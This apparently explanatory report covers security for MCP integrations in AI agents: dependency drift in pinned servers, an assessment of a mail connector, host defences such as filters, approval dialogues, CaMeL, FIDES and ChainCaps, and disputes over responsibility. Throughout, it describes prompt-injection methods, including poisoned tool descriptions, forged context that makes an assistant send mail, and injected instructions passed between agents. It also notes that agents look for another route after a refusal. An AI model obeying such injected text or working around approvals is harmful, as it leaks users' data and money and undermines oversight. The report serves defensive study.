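Users can pin a local server's code by naming an exact version in the configuration. The machine should then run that version until someone changes the entry, but a study by the network-security company Corelight shows how this can fail.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes what Corelight's James Lagermann found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. One MCP server was pinned to a fixed release, and nobody changed its configuration for five weeks. In that time it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit and the package that handles encryption.

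The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which downloads a Python package and runs it. The server came with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but `uvx` didn't use it. It fetched whatever versions currently satisfied the package's looser list of requirements. It usually reused a stored copy of the result at launch, but built a new one about every two days.

A new build is risky if it happens while a hijacked package is available. Hijacked versions are sometimes removed within minutes or hours. If one were available for six hours, and the launcher rebuilt every 48 hours with the newest version of each dependency, the chance of a build falling in that window would be about one in eight. A launcher that kept its existing build would not pick up the hijacked version.

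The servers on this workstation made over 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Code hidden in any of their dependencies would have had the same access. The threat is real, since a worm on the Python package index hit MCP-themed packages in June 2026 and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. But the article reports no malicious package on Corelight's machine, so the study shows that the machine was exposed but not that anyone broke in.

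Corelight also checked 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public index, either at every launch or at each installation or build. Lagermann said every administrator he had talked to used at least one such server, which is anecdotal but plausible given the 23 of 35.

The researchers then froze five servers by pinning each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it without the launcher and turning off update checks. Over two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and their package lists never changed.

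Frozen code gets old, however, so a team that freezes a server has to update it itself. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. A small company is unlikely to manage that by hand. An automatic alert followed by a deliberate update is a more realistic goal. Anthropic also requires local servers in its directory to use reasonably current dependencies.

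Freezing the version of a local server with valuable access is still worthwhile, because it lets someone choose when new code arrives. It doesn't help with a remote server, whose code the operator controls. It also doesn't help if the approved version was already harmful.

### Assessing a mail connector

Suppose a small travel agency wants its AI assistant to help answer customers' emails. An employee has found a connector with four tools: `search_mail`, `read_message`, `create_draft` and `send_message`. Its publisher is a software company with no ties to the agency's mail provider, which has no connector of its own. The agency asks a contractor to assess the connector.

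The official registry lists the connector under the publisher's web domain, which proves that the publisher controls the domain. The contractor finds a company address, a security contact who replies within a day, and two years of regular releases. The connector isn't in OpenAI's directory, so OpenAI hasn't reviewed it. Its absence is no sign of malice, since OpenAI would probably reject it as unofficial.

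The publisher offers hosted and local versions. The hosted version would give customers' messages and a mailbox token to a company the agency barely knows. The contractor chooses the local version and reads its source code, which contacts only the mail provider. The installation instructions use a launcher that would fetch fresh dependencies, so the contractor installs the server once, from the lock file at the commit they just read, and sets it to start without the launcher.

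A scanner flags the description of `search_mail`, which includes an instruction to use `read_message` for the full text. This is a harmless reference to another tool on the same server. The contractor reads the other descriptions and the schemas anyway and finds that the scanner missed an optional field in `create_draft` for "a summary of the conversation so far", supposedly to improve the tone. The code writes this summary to a log file. This looks like careless design rather than theft, but the agency has no reason to keep such a log.

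The sign-in page requests permission to read, send and delete mail. The provider offers narrower permissions, but the one for creating drafts also allows sending. Hiding `send_message` from the model would not remove that permission from the token, so a bug in the server could still send mail. The agency grants permission only to read, and only for the shared bookings inbox. It turns off both writing tools, which also removes the odd summary field. The assistant will write replies in the chat, and an employee will paste them into an email, which takes a few extra seconds per message.

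The assistant can already look up customer records and open web pages. The mail connector would also let it read text from strangers, which could instruct it to send a customer's details to an attacker in a web request. The agency therefore removes the web tool from the assistant that handles bookings. The contractor also checks the chat window, finds that it loads images from outside addresses, and turns that off.

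Finally, the contractor saves the list of installed packages and a copy of the tool definitions, sets up alerts for known vulnerabilities, and agrees to handle updates. If the publisher gets a new owner, or the agency wants to add a permission or another integration, the contractor will repeat the assessment. If the contractor leaves and nobody takes over the updates, the agency will disconnect the server.

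The agency approves the connector on these terms. It would have refused the hosted version, because it couldn't have checked the code and had too little reason to trust the publisher with its mail. A customer's email could still contain instructions that make the assistant write something false, such as a promise of a full refund, and the employee who pastes the reply would have to catch it.

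## What can a product do when it cannot trust the integration?

The travel agency could pay someone to read a connector's code, but the maker of a popular assistant can't do that for every server its users might add, so it has to design the host assuming that some integrations are hostile. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts known attacks on MCP by the component that should stop each one. It describes the host as the last point where software can check a tool call before it runs. It also finds that published defences mostly protect individual tools and leave gaps at the host.

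Host defences that filter text rely heavily on a model to judge it correctly. Tracking where each piece of data came from greatly reduces that reliance, but makes the agent slower or less capable.

### Filters

A filter examines tool descriptions or results before the model receives them, and blocks, removes or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some filters are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. Others prompt a general language model to find and remove suspicious passages. Either kind can be added to an existing product without changing the agent.

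*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested several filters on Alibaba's Qwen3-max model. The table shows two of them. PromptArmor here is a research filter, not the security company of that name. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks in the tool results.

| Filter | Attacks in tool results (AgentDojo) | Poisoned descriptions (MCPTox) | Refined attacks on long tasks (AgentLAB) | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed |
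|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| DataSentinel | 9.2% | 29.4% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| PromptArmor | 0.8% | 22.4% | 60.3% | 63.2% |

PromptArmor lowered task completion by only about 3 percentage points and raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 9.5 seconds. It stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks but fewer than half of those in poisoned tool descriptions. *ToolFence* suggests that the AgentDojo result may be so strong because the model behind the filter had seen those attack templates in training. Attacks refined in advance get past filters far more often than fixed benchmark attacks do.

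Some attacks contain nothing a filter could recognise. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair differing by one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft contract. The first version says company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says an automated reply would be fine. If the user has asked only for a summary, the first version falsely claims the assistant has permission to reply.

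They then measured how often a filter rated a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 50%. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 43%, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 59%.

The test is harsh because the filters were given only the emails, and whether the claim is false depends on what the user authorised, which the emails don't contain. Better training would therefore not fix this weakness, though a filter that also receives the user's request might do better. Filters are still worth having for cruder attacks, but a product shouldn't give an agent more access because a filter is in place.

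### Approval dialogues

An approval dialogue relies on the user's judgement instead of the model's. It works best when the action is plainly wrong, such as deleting a folder the user never mentioned, and less well when an attacker changes a detail of an action the user wanted.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's invoices, and an approval dialogue appears for a £480 payment to a familiar supplier. The account number might come from the user's own records or from an email a stranger sent that morning. The dialogue looks the same in both cases because it shows the tool call but not the text that led to it, so the user can't tell from it who requested the payment.

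*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a dialogue that links the proposed action to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined effect. In the WhatsApp attack, such a dialogue could have shown that the message contained chats the agent had listed earlier. The dialogue would need a reliable record of those steps and would give the user more to read.

Many users don't read what permission dialogues already show. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 (81%) said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. The sample was small and recruited through university-style mailing lists and LinkedIn, so 81% is not a good estimate for users in general.

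*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because people report problems more often than uneventful sessions, these figures don't measure how often approval fails.

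Some of these users faced hundreds of approval prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore misinterpret them as trust. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task.

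Products can reduce the number of prompts in several ways, which carry different risks:

- **Lasting permission.** OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve an action once or for longer. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limits every "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder. The ordinary version used for comparison gave unlimited permission for the whole tool.
- **A model as reviewer.** Claude Code's auto mode has a language model decide on approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond ambiguous requests. A reviewing model can also misread the situation in the same way as the agent.
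- **Approval by sandbox.** The product skips the prompt for any action inside a confined area. Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). At that rate, a session with 200 prompts would have 32.

Of these, only the sandbox doesn't depend on someone reading a request correctly. But if its owner sets the boundary too wide, the agent can do harm without triggering a permission prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with the research literature and found that the agents largely lacked the firm, low-effort controls researchers had proposed. Users often had to choose between answering many permission prompts and accepting a model's decisions with little control over them.

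### Isolation and restricted modes

Isolation removes access, so it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. A sandbox that confined Cursor's agent to the project folder would have kept the SSH key out of reach in the adding-tool attack. But the agent also couldn't have used anything outside the folder, even when the user needed it to.

A host can also restrict outgoing connections to a list of approved destinations. This stops data from reaching an unknown site, but several attacks on real products got around such lists by using an approved service. The list would need to specify the account and the operation as well as the domain, so that it could allow uploads to the company's own storage but not to anyone else's on the same service.

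Running each server in its own session keeps one server's text away from another server's tools, which neither of the other two measures does. If the host had opened a new session for the weather server, with no calendar connected, the poisoned description could not have made the model look up an appointment. Separate sessions would also stop one server's description from redirecting mail sent through another server.

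However, many useful requests need two servers at once, and passing text between sessions can undo the separation. If one session summarizes a stranger's email for another session that can send mail, an injected instruction may survive in the summary. The host can reduce this risk by passing on only a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list.

Some products offer modes that restrict what the agent can do. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so an injected instruction can't make ChatGPT send data to an attacker's site by opening an address there. Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot can run commands in a sandbox, though Claude Code also has a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A setting's effect on connectors is worth checking separately, because a sandbox on the user's machine doesn't restrict a remote server.

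Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, says an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the product needs another reliable way to check its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

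The travel agency's assistant fits the rule because it reads strangers' mail and customer records but can no longer send mail or open web pages. If it could do either, it would need supervision, which in practice often means an approval dialogue, with the weaknesses described above. As with Willison's conditions, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for instance by publishing something false.

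### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, lets an agent work with private data and untrusted text in the same task while limiting what the text can make the agent do. It builds on an earlier design by Willison that uses two language models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but not the data that tools return. The other, the quarantined model, reads that data but can't call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

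*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short plan. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in the "general" channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

1. The planner writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message. It does this before anyone has read the channel.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the messages came from and who may read them. The planner never sees the messages.
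3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that show it came from the channel.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. The text "Meeting at 3pm" came from the user's request, but the address came from untrusted messages. A policy that forbids untrusted recipients would block the call.

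Suppose someone has posted a message in the channel telling the model to send them the company's files. The quarantined model might try to obey, but it has no tools, and the plan contains no step for sending files. The attacker can still make the model return the wrong address, and only the policy check in step 4 guards against that.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models a similar case. In the model, an injected instruction cannot change an email's subject or body, but the recipient's address remains marked as untrusted because it came from someone else's text.

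The policy in step 4 would also block Bob's real address. A host could ask the user to confirm it. Because the interpreter tracks the address's source, the confirmation dialogue could show it, which ordinary approval dialogues don't do.

### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent gives work to several others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). One of the researchers also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper. The table shows the attack success rate over 949 tests for each model and set-up. "Multi-CaMeL" is the researchers' extension of CaMeL for groups of agents.

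| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

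Adding CaMeL to a product that used GPT-5.5 would therefore have lowered task completion by about 14 points without any measured gain in security. CaMeL could still help strong models, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed and a determined attacker would write better ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the 0% for GPT-5.5 as immunity. CaMeL's limit on the plan doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but on this evidence, a company would be accepting a known loss of task completion for protection against attacks that the benchmark didn't contain.

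These tests also left out the security policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the plan. Adding policies would stop some attacks on the data, such as the false address for Bob, but would probably also block more legitimate tasks.

CaMeL impairs older models more. In the *ToolFence* tests, it reduced Qwen3-max's completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks from 66.3% to 43.1% and raised the average time from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format. A host would have to do the same for many MCP servers, since about two-thirds of the tools in the survey of 1,856 had only a basic description.

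Running CaMeL in each agent failed to stop a prompt injection in one test. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injected instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

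Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted text still became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. A host would need to do the same when an integration is itself an agent, but it can't make a remote agent run by a stranger keep them separate.

A more basic weakness is that CaMeL's planner treats tool descriptions as trusted input, so a poisoned description can influence the plan from the start. In the *ToolFence* tests, CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo's tool results, but poisoned descriptions still succeeded 12.3% of the time on Qwen3-max, down from 38.1% without it.

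The weather tool's description could still lead CaMeL's planner to write a program that reads the calendar and copies the appointment into the weather request. A policy that let only the user read calendar entries could stop the interpreter from sending the appointment to the weather server. Without such a policy, CaMeL would carry out the plan.

*ToolFence* keeps two lists of tools. The agent receives the list with the descriptions that servers provide. A separate model, which writes the permissions for each task, receives only the user's request and a list that the host's maker has reviewed. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company named BillPay, the permission fixes the recipient and the amount and allows one payment. A payment to anyone else fails, regardless of the tool's description.

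This reduced the success rate of poisoned descriptions to 6.1% on Qwen3-max and lowered performance on harmless AgentDojo tasks by about 2 points. Its designers ran the tests themselves, and 29.4% of the refined attacks on long tasks still succeeded. Someone also has to review every tool before the host can use it.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the plan runs. A company might require approval from its security team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues' software examines every path through the plan, and if one skips the approval, it sends the plan back to the planner for repair. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step, but the software treats loops cautiously and so rejects some safe plans.

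### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

Microsoft researchers took a more flexible approach in FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The agent can change its plan as it goes, but labels limit what it may do after reading untrusted or private data.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the restrictions on both apply to the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

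Before a tool call, the host checks the labels with ordinary code. One rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

A simple version of this design would soon get stuck, because reading one stranger's email would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can't see, much as CaMeL does. The planner can ask a quarantined model about the text and restrict the form of the answer. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, the planner can first ask whether there is one. It can accept only yes or no, so an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't put a new instruction in it.

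Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An agent without the label checks carried out 152 of the injected tasks, but no attack that broke the rules succeeded once the checks were on. The table shows how many harmless tasks the agents completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
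| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. A product's maker would probably compare FIDES with their current agent, which completed 34 points more than FIDES. Stronger models narrow the gap. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker model. Both models are old, and tests with current ones might well show a smaller loss, as they did for CaMeL.

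FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a host would have to review them or write its own. Someone must also label the data. A mail server can often confirm a sender's address, but many services don't record who wrote each field.

### ChainCaps: limits that follow the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control that is easier to add to existing products, a proxy program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and sees the calls that pass through. Neither the model nor the servers needs to change.

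ChainCaps gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines data, the result may go only where all of its inputs could go and where the tool's own settings allow. If a tool *t* turns inputs *x₁* to *xₖ* into an output *y*, then

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x₁*) ∩ … ∩ B(*xₖ*)

Here B is the budget and Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that the output of tool *t* may have. Suppose an agent may show a salary spreadsheet to the user but not send it anywhere, and may both show and send some public figures from the web. A summary of the two inherits only the permission to be shown, so the proxy blocks an email that contains it. No chain of tools can restore a permission that one of the sources lacked, unless someone grants a signed, one-time exception.

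The researchers ran 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones on five models, three times each. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. With it, the rates fell to between 0% and 4.8%, while the agents completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call.

Those harmless tasks seem to have been fairly easy. The proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set, because it couldn't trace which parts of a long conversation had influenced a call and so treated every part as a possible influence. Starting a new session for each task reduced this to 20%.

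The results also depend on the manifests, files that specify what each tool can do and where its data may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written from a checklist, and only 27.3% with naive ones. With the naive manifests, the agent also completed only half of the harmless tasks.

A hostile server's author can't be trusted to write its manifest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a server that hides what it does can defeat the system. For an unfamiliar remote server, the safest manifest would treat everything in a call as disclosed to the operator. The dentist's appointment could then reach the weather server only if the appointment's budget allowed it. ChainCaps also controls only where data goes, so if the user has allowed an agent to delete files, a budget on the salary data won't stop an injected instruction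 from deleting them.

### Can injection ever be ruled out?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that most defences frame the problem too narrowly by trying to separate instructions from data. An email can mislead an agent without giving an instruction if it states something false. For example, if an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, the agent should pay only if the department head did approve it.

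Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. They apply the same tests to an agent's actions. An attacker can give false information for any of these tests, for instance by inventing a department head's approval.

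If an agent has exactly the same information when a refund is genuine as when an attacker has forged the approval, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. Its chance of paying the attacker is then *p*, and its chance of refusing the genuine request is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 such requests, of which 10 are forged, and can't check any of them. It can pay them all, including the 10 attackers, or refuse them all and turn away 990 people with genuine claims. If it pays half at random, it will pay about 5 attackers and wrongly refuse about 495 people. The argument doesn't imply that half of all attacks succeed or establish which mistake is worse.

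The proof also assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown this for every product. If the assistant can look up the approval in a system the attacker can't change, the situations no longer look the same and the proof doesn't apply. The two authors predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

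In their experiments, false context made an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send replies when it had been asked only to read or summarise mail. The original emails caused a reply in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model revised the emails over up to 15 rounds, with three separate tries per case, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant's standing instructions told it to act without asking the user, which made the attack easier, but many companies want agents to work that way.

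Data-flow designs would stop this attack. If the user asks for a summary, CaMeL's planner writes a plan with no step for sending mail, and a forged message can't add one. The attack worked because the same model read the email and decided whether to send a reply.

Systems like FIDES also have to allow or refuse an action when they can't check a claim, and FIDES mostly refuses. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. The right actions depend on what the agent finds in the data in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. Strict rules would therefore block much less of an office assistant's work than of the work of an assistant that pays bills.

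CaMeL can allow such actions if the user asks for them in advance. For example, a user might tell it to pay the refund if the department head has approved it. The plan then includes the payment, and an attacker only needs to make the refund look approved. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of the plan, since the user asked for that step, but the money can still be lost.

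*ToolFence* reports the same limit in a test of its permissions. All five harmful actions that the system wrongly allowed came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The system correctly traced the number to the user but couldn't detect that someone had deceived them. Calling the landlord on a phone number the user already had would have shown whether the account number was genuine.

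## Who is responsible when every layer passes the problem on?

A host could compare tool descriptions with the ones a user approved, and a framework could refuse duplicate tool names, but someone has to take responsibility for each safeguard. Before publishing their July 2026 measurements, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations whose software carries a server's text towards the model, and the organisations rejected all five.

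| Who received the report | What it concerned | The reply, in short |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, first report | The library passes on a server's text unchecked | The library should pass on what the server sent and is the wrong place for validation |
| LangChain, second report | Calls to MCP tools skip the check against the tool's schema | The library works as intended |
| Maintainers of the MCP SDK | Rug pulls | The host's review of tool calls is the protection |
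| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation calls servers trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them like any outside service |

AutoGen and Haystack, like LangChain, are frameworks for building agents.

### The replies on their own terms

The SDK's maintainers correctly pointed out that a notification can't protect anyone if the attacker controls it, since the operator of a hostile server can change its tools without announcing the change. They rely instead on the host's review of tool calls, but that review shows only the effect of a changed description, which was easy to miss in the WhatsApp attack. The host is also well placed to compare old and new descriptions because it can keep a record between launches, but the SDK could supply the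 code for the comparison.

LangChain's first reply is defensible because many applications share the library, and a rule that suits one could break another. The false alarms from the simple description scanner show how easily that could happen.

The second reply is harder to accept, because the reported function never checks an MCP tool call's arguments against the tool's schema and does not warn the developer. This check requires no judgement about meaning. It would not stop a poisoned description, because a stolen key passed as an argument is still valid text, but developers could reasonably assume that the check runs.

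Microsoft's argument follows a normal rule for judging vulnerability reports, which is to ask what attackers gain beyond the access they already have. A malicious local server already runs code on the user's machine, so a poisoned description adds little. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies the same rule to local servers. It excludes reports in which one side of a local connection only crashes or stalls the other, but keeps them in scope if an attacker could reach the same code remotely. Microsoft's reply doesn't distinguish between local and remote servers, even though the operator of a remote server starts with no access to the user's calendar or mail and can gain it through a poisoned description.

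deepset's comparison with other outside services overlooks that an MCP server's text can change what the model does with every other tool. deepset did promise to clarify the implications in its documentation, which would at least tell developers that the vetting is up to them.

Suppose the weather server from the earlier example has received details of the user's dentist appointment. The framework passed on the text as designed, the user chose the server, and the host showed the call for review. These replies can all be true even though the data leaked, and the user bears the loss without having seen the tool description.

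### Is there really nobody?

Shaikh and Montaruli describe a "structural accountability vacuum", in which the maintainers of the specification, the SDK and the frameworks, and the model providers, each hold the next layer responsible. The replies they quote don't quite fit that description, and none mentions a model provider. The SDK's maintainers said the host was responsible. LangChain didn't say who was responsible in its replies, although flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes the company in a related dispute as leaving validation to the application's author. Microsoft and deepset left the problem to whoever chooses the servers.

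Responsibility therefore falls on those at the end of the chain, the developer of the finished application and its user. These developers range from large companies that can afford to label data and check every call to individuals following a tutorial.

The researchers also sent reports to very few organisations. Of the eleven frameworks they tested, only LangChain and Haystack received one. AutoGen was not one of the eleven, since the study tested AG2, a community-run offshoot. They sent no report to the maker of a finished host such as Cursor, or to any company in its role as a model provider. These are two of the most important layers, so five rejections from four organisations can't show that companies at every layer refuse responsibility.

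In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly every attack, which suggests that some model providers invest in defence. But according to the study, no provider guarantees a level of resistance in a service agreement, and a new version can be less resistant than the old one, as Mistral's was.

The protocol's maintainers have accepted some duties as well. They invite reports of flaws in the specification and the SDKs. Under their policy, whoever receives a report checks whether the other official SDKs share the flaw, so that the fixes can be released together. A Model Context Protocol security interest group also offers a contact for people who have filed a report but can't reach the right maintainer.

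The Model Context Protocol specification has some binding security requirements, although Mohiuddin claims in a June 2026 Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body) that it has none. For example, it forbids servers to accept tokens meant for other services. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* also requires a host with one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command in full and get their approval before running it.

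The criticism is more accurate for tool descriptions. The Model Context Protocol overview says hosts must obtain consent before calling a tool, but it writes "must" in lower case, and the same page makes the word binding only when it is in capitals. The only such word in capitals in the security section is "SHOULD", in the sentence that states MCP cannot enforce its own security principles.

Microsoft's position seems to depend on the product. It rejected the AutoGen report about changing schemas, yet its *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that compares tool schemas with a recorded baseline and grades any changes by severity. The gateway must refuse a call if one of its checks malfunctions.

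The example servers come closer to the vacuum that Shaikh and Montaruli describe. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for these servers describes them as teaching examples, not production-ready software, and rules out vulnerability reports about them. That is reasonable for teaching examples, but coding agents have kept installing old Anthropic servers that nobody will patch.

### The dispute over local servers

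A more public argument concerns the official SDKs, which run whatever command a configuration contains, whether or not it starts a server. OX Security raised this with Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin, about a month after Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation. Anthropic replied that local servers worked this way and that it considered the design a secure default. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another statement, in which Anthropic said this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file.

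LangChain and FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, also defended the behaviour, saying it was expected. Google described the behaviour in its Gemini CLI as a known issue with no fix planned in the near term. It did not claim that the behaviour was right, although flyingpenguin counts its reply as the same answer.

About a week after OX Security's private report, Anthropic changed its documentation to advise caution with local servers but did not change the code, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*.

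OX Security argues that a single change in the SDKs would protect every product built on them. Without it, tens of thousands of developers each have to discover the danger and guard against it. OX Security made more than 30 disclosures to get individual projects fixed, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. Even Flowise's developers tried to guard against the danger and failed. According to Patch Day Alert, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also considers the flaw systemic.

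Anthropic has a better case than it made in its short replies. Starting a local server means starting a program, and the SDK can't check whether a program is an MCP server without running it. The first exchange of messages was never a safety check, and a malicious program could complete it correctly, which weakens flyingpenguin's objection that the SDK executes first and validates second. The SDK also can't distinguish a command written by the developer from one supplied by a stranger. OX Security itself labels a fixed command as intended behaviour and one taken from user input as bad practice, which places the mistake in the application.

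OX Security proposed four changes, and flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic declined them all. One was to run only commands from a manifest, presumably a file that declares in advance how a server starts.

| Proposed change | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run only commands from a manifest | A stranger typing any command into a settings page | A malicious server that comes with its own manifest |
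| Block high-risk programs by default | The crudest commands | Launchers such as `npx`, which honest servers use and which can start other programs |
| Require a "dangerous mode" setting for commands built at run time | Mistakes that a code reviewer would notice because of the setting | Developers who copy the setting from an example |
| Require marketplaces to accept only manifests signed by identified developers | Anonymous fakes in those marketplaces | Servers copied from GitHub |

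The Flowise case counts against the second proposal as well as against Anthropic, because the researchers got in through a launcher that Flowise allowed. A list of complete commands would be safer, but only the application's developer knows which servers it needs. The "dangerous mode" setting would be easy to add, but OX Security's sample code includes it alongside an ordinary fixed command. If every local server needed the setting, developers would soon add it without thinking.

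Anthropic's argument about permission is the weakest part of its position. It applies to a code editor in which someone accepts a change to a file, but not to the attack on Langflow, in which no user took part. Even in editors, the screen for approving a configuration change doesn't make clear that accepting it will run a program, as *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out.

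The protocol's own rules partly support that criticism. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) dates the consent requirement for local servers to 25 November 2025, about six weeks before OX Security contacted Anthropic. The detailed guidance on displaying the command covers one-click installation, but it doesn't clearly cover an agent that edits the configuration itself, as happened in the Windsurf attack.

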